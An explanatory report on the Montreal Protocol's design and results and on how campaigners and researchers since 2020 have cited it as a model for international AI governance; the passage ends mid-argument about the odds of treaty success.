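# Calls for a Montreal Protocol for AI and what their authors meant

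## What the Montreal Protocol required and achieved

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limited, and later ended, production of most of the chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It has 198 parties and is probably the most admired environmental agreement in existence. Since about 2018 campaigners, researchers and commentators have cited it as a model or precedent for governing artificial intelligence (AI). They have different parts of the treaty in mind when they do so, and some of the comparisons turn on details that short accounts get wrong, such as how many governments took part at the start and whether the original text banned production of the chemicals. (It did not.)

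### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. When there is less ozone, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it damages skin and eyes and can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Most accounts mention skin cancer first, including *Repair delayed* (2026), a report on the state of the ozone layer in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

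The treaty's first target was a family of compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon: the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers put them in spray cans and refrigerators, used them to blow foam and sold them as solvents. CFCs suited all these jobs because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over years they drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions then follow:

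Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, it gives up that oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before another reaction takes it out of the cycle. Bromine does the same and does more damage per atom. Much of the man-made bromine came from halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

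The loss is worst over Antarctica in the southern spring. According to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of winds called the polar vortex circles the continent and traps very cold air. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine and bromine into forms that can destroy ozone. The result is the ozone hole, a region of severe thinning that opens and closes every year. The vortex's temperature and size depend on the weather, so the hole can grow from one year to the next even while chlorine levels fall.

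CFCs also persist in the atmosphere, CFC-11 for around fifty years and CFC-12 for around a hundred, so a country that stops making them today will see the full benefit only late in the century.

### Who signed, and who joined later

Governments negotiated the protocol under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty that required countries to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut ozone-depleting substances. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community (the forerunner of the European Union) signed the protocol in Montreal. The signatories included the United States, Japan and the main producing countries of Western Europe. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, because at least eleven states accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it by then.

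The protocol's 198 parties joined over more than two decades, although popular accounts sometimes have them all meeting in Montreal in 1987. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Australia and Argentina signed in June 1988, and that Algeria joined in 1992, Angola in 2000, Afghanistan in 2004 and Andorra in 2009. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both after the parties had agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs. South Sudan, now a party, did not exist until 2011.

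About two dozen governments made the original agreement in 1987, and the other parties joined over the following decades. Ratification became universal on 16 September 2009, twenty-two years to the day after the first signatures. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, notes on its page *Treaties and Decisions* that the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol were the first treaties in UN history to achieve this.

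### What each country had to limit

The treaty's limits apply to controlled substances, meaning chemicals listed in its annexes. The original list had five CFCs and three halons. For each group a party has to keep two annual totals under a ceiling, its production and its consumption. "Consumption" has a special sense here:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Under this definition, a government needs figures only from customs and from chemical plants, of which there were few. It does not have to track the use of individual spray cans or leaks from individual refrigerators.

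The chemicals differ in how much harm they do, so the treaty weights each one by its ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone that a given mass of the chemical destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1.0 by definition. CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year therefore has a production of

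(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes.

Suppose the same country also imports 30 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and exports 20 tonnes of its CFC-11. Its consumption is then 140 + 30 − 20 = 150 weighted tonnes. To cut consumption by 20%, it must eliminate 30 weighted tonnes. It could give up 30 tonnes of CFC-11, 37.5 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each. The government and its industry can choose, and can start with whatever use is cheapest to replace. They cannot offset CFCs against halons, because each group has its own ceiling. Without separate ceilings, giving up just 3 tonnes of halon-1301, which has a weight of 10, would cover the whole cut.

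CFCs already inside a finished product, such as an imported refrigerator, do not count as imports of a controlled substance. Parties may also deduct from their totals any quantities they destroy by approved methods and, since a change in 1990, any used as feedstock, meaning that a factory uses them up entirely in making another chemical. The feedstock deduction is now one of the main reasons the ozone layer may recover late, though it looked harmless in 1990.

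### The timetable and its tightening

The 1987 timetable was modest by later standards. Parties had to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them by 20% from July 1993 and cut them by 50% from July 1998. They had to freeze halons from 1992 but did not have to cut them. Producers could exceed their production ceiling by 10% of the 1986 level (15% at the last step) to supply developing countries or to let parties concentrate production in fewer plants. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the whole schedule by ten years. The parties could also reverse the 50% step if two-thirds of them, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted against it.

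The parties then tightened the schedule twice in five years, at London in 1990 and at Copenhagen in 1992.

| Version | Ceiling on the five original CFCs, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Under the original text, the imaginary country that consumed 150 weighted tonnes in 1986 could have kept consuming 75 tonnes a year indefinitely from 1998. After Copenhagen, its limit was 37.5 tonnes in 1994 and zero from 1996, apart from exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero. Governments agreed only to halve CFC consumption in 1987, and they adopted the well-known ban in 1990 and 1992.

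The parties agreed to the London cuts on 29 June 1990, and the cuts entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the reprint in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They took effect this quickly because an adjustment to the limits on chemicals already listed binds every party without new ratification.

Adding a chemical to the treaty requires a formal amendment, which each party must ratify. The London amendment added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, both solvents. The Copenhagen amendment added methyl bromide, a fumigant, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was adopting as a less harmful replacement for CFCs. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has separate control articles for ten groups of chemicals.

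The tenth group, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contains no chlorine or bromine and so does not destroy ozone. Industry therefore turned to HFCs as CFCs and HCFCs went out of use. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the treaty. The Kigali Amendment keeps the old formula but weights each gas by how much a tonne of it warms the climate.

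The Kigali Amendment also phases HFCs down to a low level, whereas the earlier rules phased CFCs out to about zero. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group of developing countries by 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), gives these figures and reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. As of October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol, which has universal membership, had ratified the amendment.

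### What happened to the chemicals and to the ozone

The fall in controlled substances is the treaty's clearest result. When the parties met again in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, put the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the meeting. That figure covers only the uses that the treaty limits, so it excludes feedstock and gas still leaking from old refrigerators and foam.

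The decline is slower in the air, as expected, because the chemicals are long-lived. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole.

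The ozone hole is a noisier measure. In 2025 it was among the smallest in decades. According to the annual bulletin of WMO (2026), the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA put its average area between 7 September and 13 October at 25 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the United States. The agency's scientists attributed its size to an unusually large and strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

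Neither 2025, which suggests success, nor 2026, which suggests failure, is good evidence about the treaty alone, because the weather affects both. The concentration of chlorine and bromine is a better measure because it does not vary with the weather. Newman's estimate of 3.5 million square kilometres is also useful because it holds the weather fixed and changes only the chemicals. It probably understates the treaty's effect, because it compares 2026 with the peak of 2000, and concentrations would presumably have kept rising past that peak without the treaty.

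Officials usually quote ozone forecasts from the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page has the next edition's executive summary and lists the core report for release at the end of the year, so the 2022 dates are due for revision.

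Scientists also date the recovery by estimating when the total chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by destructive power, will return to its 1980 level. Writers often confuse this date with the date when ozone itself will recover. The estimate moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* examines this 17-year delay. Part of it comes from improved calculations, such as revised estimates of how long the chemicals last, and the rest comes from real emissions, many of them lawful. Ozone can recover before the chlorine and bromine total returns to its 1980 level, because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone.

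The use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock is growing. When negotiators exempted it, they expected production to shrink and factories to lose about 0.5% of what they made. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. They calculate that if this continues, it will delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. Down To Earth converted this delay into a recovery date of about 2073 and compared it with WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world. But 2073 appears to be the chlorine date of 2066 plus seven years, so the two dates are not comparable. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the study, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in an interview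 with MIT and added that production for other purposes has nearly stopped.

The parties also have yet to explain why the amount of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere does not match the emissions that countries report. At the November 2026 meeting, they asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. They know about the mismatch only because these gases mix throughout the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without any government's permission.

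People who call for a Montreal Protocol for AI have different features of the treaty in mind. Some propose copying its limits on listed products, the timetable that countries tightened after signing, the assessment panels, the trade measures against countries outside the treaty, or the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs. Others cite the protocol only as an example of countries managing to cooperate.

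## Who has compared AI governance to the ozone treaty since 2018

Comparisons between AI governance and the ozone treaty are fairly rare and mostly recent. The table below lists ten, six of them from 2025 or 2026. The table is probably incomplete, because people also make the comparison in talks, podcasts and campaign pages that are hard to search. Fewer than half of the ten discuss a specific feature of the treaty's design.

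### The Montreal Declaration has nothing to do with ozone

A search for "Montreal" and "AI" is likely to turn up *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 ethics statement that members of the public can sign. Its stated aims are to develop an ethical framework for AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a forum for national and international discussion. It shares a city with the ozone treaty but is otherwise unconnected to it. It sets no limits on any product and creates no duties for states.

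The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, refers to a "Montreal Convention" in its report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but that is an aviation treaty, not the ozone treaty. People who date the ozone comparison to 2018 may be thinking of the Declaration, since the earliest real comparison in the table is from 2020.

### The thin record before 2023

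In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one international body should govern AI or whether many overlapping bodies could do the job. They looked for answers in the history of other international agreements and found evidence for both sides in the ozone treaty, though that comparison is a small part of the paper.

Cihon and colleagues saw a case for a central body in the trouble with HFCs, the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that turned out to warm the climate. Nobody had authority over both the ozone and the climate agreements, so the conflict lasted until the Kigali Amendment. They also described a trade-off that counts against a central body, because a powerful one probably has to either restrict its membership to keep strict rules or weaken its rules to attract everyone. But they named ozone and trade as successful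 regimes that gained members and strengthened commitments over time.

They also traced the targets and timetables of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, back to the Montreal Protocol, and from there to an earlier agreement on cross-border air pollution. They suggested that early decisions about AI could shape later rules in the same way. They advised watching whether the existing patchwork of AI bodies could organise itself, and did not ask for an ozone-style treaty.

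The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) is at most a forerunner of comparisons between AI governance and the ozone treaty. The institute is a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, including AI. In 2021 it gave its annual award to three people who had helped to save the ozone layer, including Solomon and Andersen. The host asked about lessons for climate change and for "other global catastrophic and existential risks", and the guests talked mainly about climate. For example, Andersen, a former co-chair of the treaty's technology and economics panel, wanted to bring nitrous oxide under the Montreal Protocol and to use its framework for a methane treaty.

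The shortage of earlier examples is not very surprising. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues called research on the global governance of AI "relatively nascent", and few AI treaties had been drafted.

### Three uses that look alike

Writers who mention the Montreal Protocol when discussing AI may be doing so in passing, claiming that cooperation is possible, or proposing to copy part of the treaty.

Only one of the ten calls mentions the ozone treaty purely in passing. Meer's *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI*, a 2026 essay in an online magazine, lists it as one of five historic achievements, alongside agreements on the conduct of war, nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and climate change. The essay then criticizes countries for being better at making pacts than at keeping them. The Montreal Protocol is a poor example of that, given its 99.5% phase-out, but the essay takes nothing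 specific from any of the five. Passing mentions are surely more common than one in ten, but they are harder to find because essays aren't titled after them.

Five calls cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can act together against a dangerous technology. The fullest comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) presented a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict AI research. MIRI published a full draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

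In the talk, the ozone treaty came last in a list of precedents, after agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Scher said that measures like these "have been done before to some extent", so nobody should dismiss them as crazy, but that this does not make them easy. The draft's mechanisms come mostly from arms control. Scher named the proposed monitoring body after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and compared its inspections on request with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

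Scher also pointed out that the AI industry is much larger than the CFC industry was, and guessed that the difference is about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirty times. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion at the time of the protocol, whereas the chip maker Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the size of a market and the second is what investors would pay for a company.

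Three more calls use the treaty in the same way. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent for putting advanced AI under one multinational body. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, had Solomon on its podcast in September 2025 to explain how the treaty came about. The campaign group PauseAI cites the treaty in support of a pause.

The fifth is a Canadian campaign page from 2026, *The Godfathers of AI, on the record*, which asks Canada's Parliament to convene an emergency global summit on AI. It argues that Canada hosted the ozone conference in 1987 and the landmine conference in Ottawa in 1997, both times "when the biggest powers could not". The quoted claim is fair for landmines, because the United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, but it is wrong for ozone. The United States signed the protocol on the first day, and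 the UN Environment Programme, not Canada, ran the negotiations.

The remaining four take up a feature of the treaty's design, though not all of them recommend copying it:

- *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a general convention with specific protocols to go with it.
- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the technology transfer and financial help that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. It suggests similar arrangements for countries or companies that fear safety measures will put them at a disadvantage. It also warns that AI moves faster than environmental problems do, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.
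- *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how states leave treaties, and includes the withdrawal clauses of the ozone agreements in an appendix. A party to the Montreal Protocol can leave on a year's notice once its obligations have applied for four years, and no state has ever done so. An easy exit evidently did not empty the ozone treaty, although a government with more at stake in AI than any had in CFCs might behave differently.
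- Cihon and colleagues belong here too, since they drew lessons about how to build an institution.

Proposals that borrow the trade measures or the payments to developing countries would add to this last group.

A writer can want very strict limits on AI and still borrow little from the ozone treaty. Scher is the clearest case.

| Date | Author | Taken from the ozone treaty | Asked for AI | Would it bind states? |
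|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Cihon and colleagues | Growth in members and commitments; the HFC conflict as a warning | Monitoring of how well existing AI bodies coordinate | No |
| October 2023 | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | The CFC phase-out as a precedent | One multinational body for advanced AI, after national moratoria | Yes |
| 2024 | *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | A general convention with specific protocols | The same sequence, including a protocol on safety and security | Yes |
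| August 2025 | *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Technology transfer and financial help | Joint safety research and economic arrangements for those who lose out | Not specified |
| August 2025 | Scher | The CFC ban as one precedent among several | A ban on large training runs and limits on research | Yes |
| September 2025 | Center for Humane Technology | Proof that governments can coordinate | Global coordination on uncontrolled AI | Not specified |
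| July 2026 | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Withdrawal clauses | Limits on frontier AI, with attention to how states may leave | Yes |
| 2026 | *The Godfathers of AI, on the record* | Canada's role as host | An emergency summit convened by Canada | No |
| 2026 | Meer | A place in a list of five agreements | An answer to whether AI needs a global regime | Not specified |
| Undated | PauseAI | Proof that governments can coordinate | A treaty to pause the most powerful systems | Yes |

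The table omits two related works. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares the harms of AI and CFCs, but not the remedies. People who used CFC refrigerators damaged the ozone layer for everyone else, and data centres' emissions could likewise hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) applies the treaty's incentives and penalties to cyberspace rather than AI.

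### An exchange on an AI safety forum

People who worry about AI have also argued over the comparison among themselves. On one AI safety forum, a commenter replied "Maybe we can" to the claim that the world cannot cooperate to avoid artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The commenter cited the ozone treaty, saying that scientists found CFCs were harmful, governments believed them, and CFC use fell by 99.7%. But the commenter also said that about 15 years passed between the discovery and the protocol (it was 13, counting from the first scientific paper in 1974), and that the world might not have that long to act on AI.

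Another user replied that climate change has had far more attention than AGI, yet scientists have still not persuaded the world to cooperate on it. The user had seen the ozone example many times and thought it misleading, because CFCs never mattered much to the economy and were easy to replace.

The first objection seems weaker to optimists and pessimists alike, because it shows that attention does not guarantee cooperation, and the first commenter had not claimed that it does. The second is more serious because it gives a reason why ozone might have been a special case. It depends on how replaceable CFCs looked to governments and companies in 1987, before the substitutes were on sale.

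One user defended the comparison on different grounds in a related forum discussion that began on the treaty's anniversary in 2024. The user argued that only a handful of companies build frontier AI, all in one country, so a temporary pause would not be that hard to arrange. This argument leaves out China's developers, who would have an obvious reason to continue.

In a third discussion, a reader accepted many of the parallels in an article on the subject but could not see what anyone should do about them. The article's author replied with three lessons, the first being to set capability thresholds that determine whether a company may release a model. The author thought the ozone treaty worked because scientists had given governments specific things to measure. This is partly right, but the treaty made governments count tonnes of chemicals, which customs officers and factories already recorded.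 Methods for testing what an AI model can do are much less settled.

### How ozone ranks among the analogies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judged nuclear models dominant in AI governance, above all in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Because Hatz searched for terms such as "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", the count shows that the nuclear literature is large, but not what share of all analogies it makes up. Hatz cites two wider reviews of proposals to support the claim of dominance.

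After nuclear control, the most common comparisons are with several institutions that each do one job AI planners want done. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses science for governments, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools research. Hatz, though, counts CERN among the nuclear models. The World Internet Conference report draws lessons from nuclear safety, the IPCC, trade, health, aviation and shipping. The ozone treaty appears to be invoked much less often than any of these, but nobody seems to have counted, and the order of the models between it and nuclear control is unknown.

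Part of the reason is how researchers choose their cases. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements: the IAEA, the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They chose technologies with both civilian and military uses, which ruled out CFCs. Yet two of their lessons are that agreements must adapt to new technology and that sharing benefits encourages countries to join. The ozone treaty has a strong record on both, so they left out some of the best evidence for these lessons.

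People who draft treaty text also tend to draw on weapons treaties. Andrea Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC paper, which cites CFCs as a precedent. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drew on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements to propose a ban on AI systems above a set amount of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats those regimes as the strongest precedents. It derives quotas on chip production, among other measures, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, although national production limits are the central mechanism of the Montreal Protocol.

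The ozone comparison can still be useful despite its low ranking. Hatz argues that an analogy can help even when the two cases differ considerably, for example by supplying concepts, showing what would fail, or making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Scher wanted roughly the last of these from the ozone treaty.

*AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), an opinion article in the Australian online journal Pearls and Irritations, favors a different environmental agreement, the 2015 climate accord, as a model. It argues that AI is more diffuse and more embedded in commerce than nuclear technology, so it needs something more flexible than a classic treaty, with voluntary commitments and substantial verification. Cihon and colleagues had already described a drawback of that flexibility in the climate case. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could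 join without a Senate vote, and the United States left anyway.

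## The treaty as proof that countries can cooperate on a technology

The claim that the ozone treaty proves countries can cooperate is modest, because it leaves open what limits on AI would look like. It is mainly a reply to people who think trying to slow the AI race is pointless because nobody can do it.

### Harris on inevitability

In his April 2025 TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, distinguished between believing that the AI race is inevitable and believing that it is difficult to stop (Harris, 2025). A company that thinks the race is inevitable builds the technology because it expects someone else to do so otherwise. Its rivals reason the same way, and their shared expectation keeps the race going. People who think the race is merely difficult to stop will at least look for a way to stop it.

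Harris gave three cases in which people could have wrongly called the outcome inevitable: nuclear testing, the genetic editing of human embryos, and the ozone hole. The second is a weak example, because a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and no worldwide treaty covers the practice. Harris also told the audience that AI is "much harder to solve than these examples", but that people had hardly tried.

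Five months later, Harris and co-host Aza Raskin devoted an episode of their podcast Your Undivided Attention, *The Crisis That United Humanity*, to the ozone case. Their guest was Susan Solomon, who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out what was causing the ozone hole. Harris asked listeners to imagine that every company and government of the time had thought the damage inevitable and so had never looked for another path. The Center for Humane Technology's accompanying newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, called inevitability a spell that people can break.

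Solomon described the groups of experts who reported to the treaty's members on the science, the substitutes, and the effects and costs. At this point Harris imagined "something like a Montreal Protocol for AI". Harris said that many countries have private companies building AI very quickly, and that those companies share little information and lack even a common vocabulary for the risks. Governments could oversee their own companies and pool what their experts know. Harris mentioned recent talks in Shanghai between US and Chinese AI safety researchers as a possible start.

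This sketch contains no limits. It is closer to the Vienna Convention, which required countries to cooperate and exchange information, than to the Montreal Protocol that followed it.

Raskin suggested that cooperation could instead begin with China, which might ban the most powerful AI at home if everyone came to see that it was uncontrollable. Other countries could then agree to the same red line without fear of falling behind. Raskin was not sure how believable this was, but found it more believable than any other route. Similarly, American shoppers turned against CFC sprays before most of the world did. American manufacturers lost sales, which gave them a reason to want their foreign rivals under the same rules. A Chinese ban might have a similar effect on Chinese companies, but American AI companies would still be racing one another.

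According to the page for the Center for Humane Technology's episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" met in Montreal. The page even corrects Harris for putting the number at 190. But the UN has 193 members, and only about two dozen governments signed in 1987. The smaller number of signatories arguably makes the precedent more useful, because readers need only believe that the main producers can start and others can join later, not that 198 governments can agree within two years of a discovery. The main producers of frontier AI are in even fewer countries than the CFC makers were.

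### Solomon's three conditions

Solomon thinks people act on an environmental problem when it is personal, perceptible and practical. She had already applied these "three Ps" to climate change, including in MIT's *Rising to the climate challenge*. On the podcast she explained how ozone met each one.

The problem was personal because people were afraid of skin cancer, and telling them that the added risk was small did not reassure them. It was perceptible because scientists could show that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by half. It also had practical solutions. Most were other chemicals, but some were simpler. For example, manufacturers had used CFCs to clean electronics, and tests found that lemon juice and water cleaned simple products fairly well.

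Solomon gave much of the credit to shoppers. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, warned that continued use of spray cans might thin the ozone layer by about 5% in a hundred years. There was no ozone hole yet, and Americans had bought 2.9 billion spray cans the year before, but so many of them switched to stick deodorants and other substitutes that sales plummeted. Europeans didn't make the same switch, and Solomon doubted that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans hadn't. She said that sprays made up 75% of world CFC use when the hole appeared, but that figure probably fits the early 1970s better than 1985, since the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Her main point still holds, because the pressure from consumers came first.

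When Harris turned to AI, Solomon said she was no expert on it but thought there might be "a big difference" between it and ozone. The public had demanded action on ozone, and she did not see the same demand on AI. She said the companies' incentives differed too, because chemical firms had no great reason to stay in CFCs if they could sell something else, whereas AI companies are thinking about the enormous amounts of money they expect to make. She concluded that AI would need more public engagement. She added that many people in the 1970s and 1980s already cared about the environment and had seen smog and the pesticide DDT brought under control, while AI is new and some people think that more technology is simply good.

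The hosts suggested that AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, might make the problem personal. Ozone loss over Antarctica had seemed remote until scientists measured similar losses over the Arctic, closer to where people live. Similarly, people who have never thought about superintelligence may know someone a chatbot has harmed.

That could well create public pressure, but perhaps for the wrong rules. Shoppers who gave up spray cans were giving up the chemical that destroyed ozone, but a law on AI companions that parents get passed may not affect the training of more powerful models.

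The practical condition is also hard to meet, because nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI to put on the market. Harris proposed committing to another path before knowing what it is. An example from Solomon partly supports this. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in several pollutants from new cars without telling manufacturers how to achieve it. Their executives told Congress that it was impossible. A General Motors engineer then followed a committee staff member into the men's room and said that the company could build a clean car if lawmakers told it to. The industry met the target somewhat late. So an industry's claim that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is. But lawmakers could measure a car's exhaust emissions, and there is no equally clear measure of whether an AI model is safe.

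Solomon emphasizes public demand, but she said there was hardly any for the Kigali Amendment, because most people did not know about it. Environmental groups and industry both wanted the switch away from HFCs, and in 2022 the US Senate ratified the amendment, which she had thought would never happen. A treaty can evidently advance without a public campaign when companies have a replacement to sell and negotiators already have a working agreement to amend, but neither condition holds for AI.

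### PauseAI's list and Scher's narrower claim

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* relies on the number of precedents more than on any one of them. It lists eight, starting with the Montreal Protocol. The other seven are the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and weather warfare, the Outer Space Treaty, the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, the IAEA, and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning.

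The list mixes several kinds of success. The ozone treaty's result can be measured in the atmosphere. The Biological Weapons Convention has no way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. According to Uppsala University (2026), major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001, and the same powers now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The cloning declaration is not binding. PauseAI acknowledges that there was no formal agreement, but counts cloning as a success because some 60 countries banned it anyway and no case has been verified. This outcome is evidence for national bans as much as for treaties.

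PauseAI also argues that AI could in one respect be easier to restrict than its precedents, because a pause would stop the development of future models without taking away a product people already enjoy. This is a real advantage over CFCs, which were in millions of homes. PauseAI's suggestion that there are few companies to lobby against a pause is much less convincing. The Canadian petition for an AI summit, citing the lobbying watchdog Public Citizen, reports that five AI companies spend roughly $500 million a year on lobbying.

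Scher made the narrower claim that precedents make a treaty conceivable, though not easy. Scher argued that people in AI are used to almost no regulation and would find the proposals less strange if they compared AI with other dangerous fields. For example, the US government has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and in 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

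Scher acknowledged that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and that most people regard chemical and biological weapons as dangerous but do not yet see AI that way. Scher also noted that the same advances that make AI more useful make it more dangerous. Political will came first on Scher's list of what is still missing. In the talk, Scher also described verifying a research ban as a weak point, because governments might hide small data centres and teams of scientists.

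Scher could point to a precedent for nearly every part of MIRI's draft treaty, but each came from a different agreement. These precedents do not show that governments could do all these things at once, under one treaty and against one industry. MIRI's annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, partly allows for this by expecting different treaties to cover different parts. Its authors describe the text as illustrative and say that they are not policymakers.

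### Canada as the host

The Canadian petition, headed *The Godfathers of AI are warning the world*, draws a different lesson from the same event. The campaigners argue that a middle power should call the emergency summit, because the United States and China have the most at stake and are the least free to convene one. Besides the summit, the petition asks Parliament for legal liability for harm that AI causes and a national body to manage the effects on workers.

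The 1997 landmine treaty is the better of the petition's two examples of a middle power taking the lead. Canada convened the negotiations after talks at the UN's disarmament conference had deadlocked, and the treaty now binds 164 countries. But the United States and China stayed out, and an AI treaty without them would not cover most of the companies it was meant for. The ozone treaty included the main producers, but the United States was already one of the governments pressing for cuts. Neither treaty shows a middle power bringing reluctant great powers into a binding agreement, which is what the petition needs.

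The petition also calls for the "first serious" global summit on AI governance, but getting governments to meet has not been the main obstacle so far. Britain hosted a global AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, which both the United States and China attended, and it produced a non-binding declaration.

### What one success says about the odds

The ozone treaty shows that countries can limit a profitable technology, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they are to succeed again.

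Suppose that governments have tried fifty times to limit something profitable and dangerous, and that each attempt had only a 5% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

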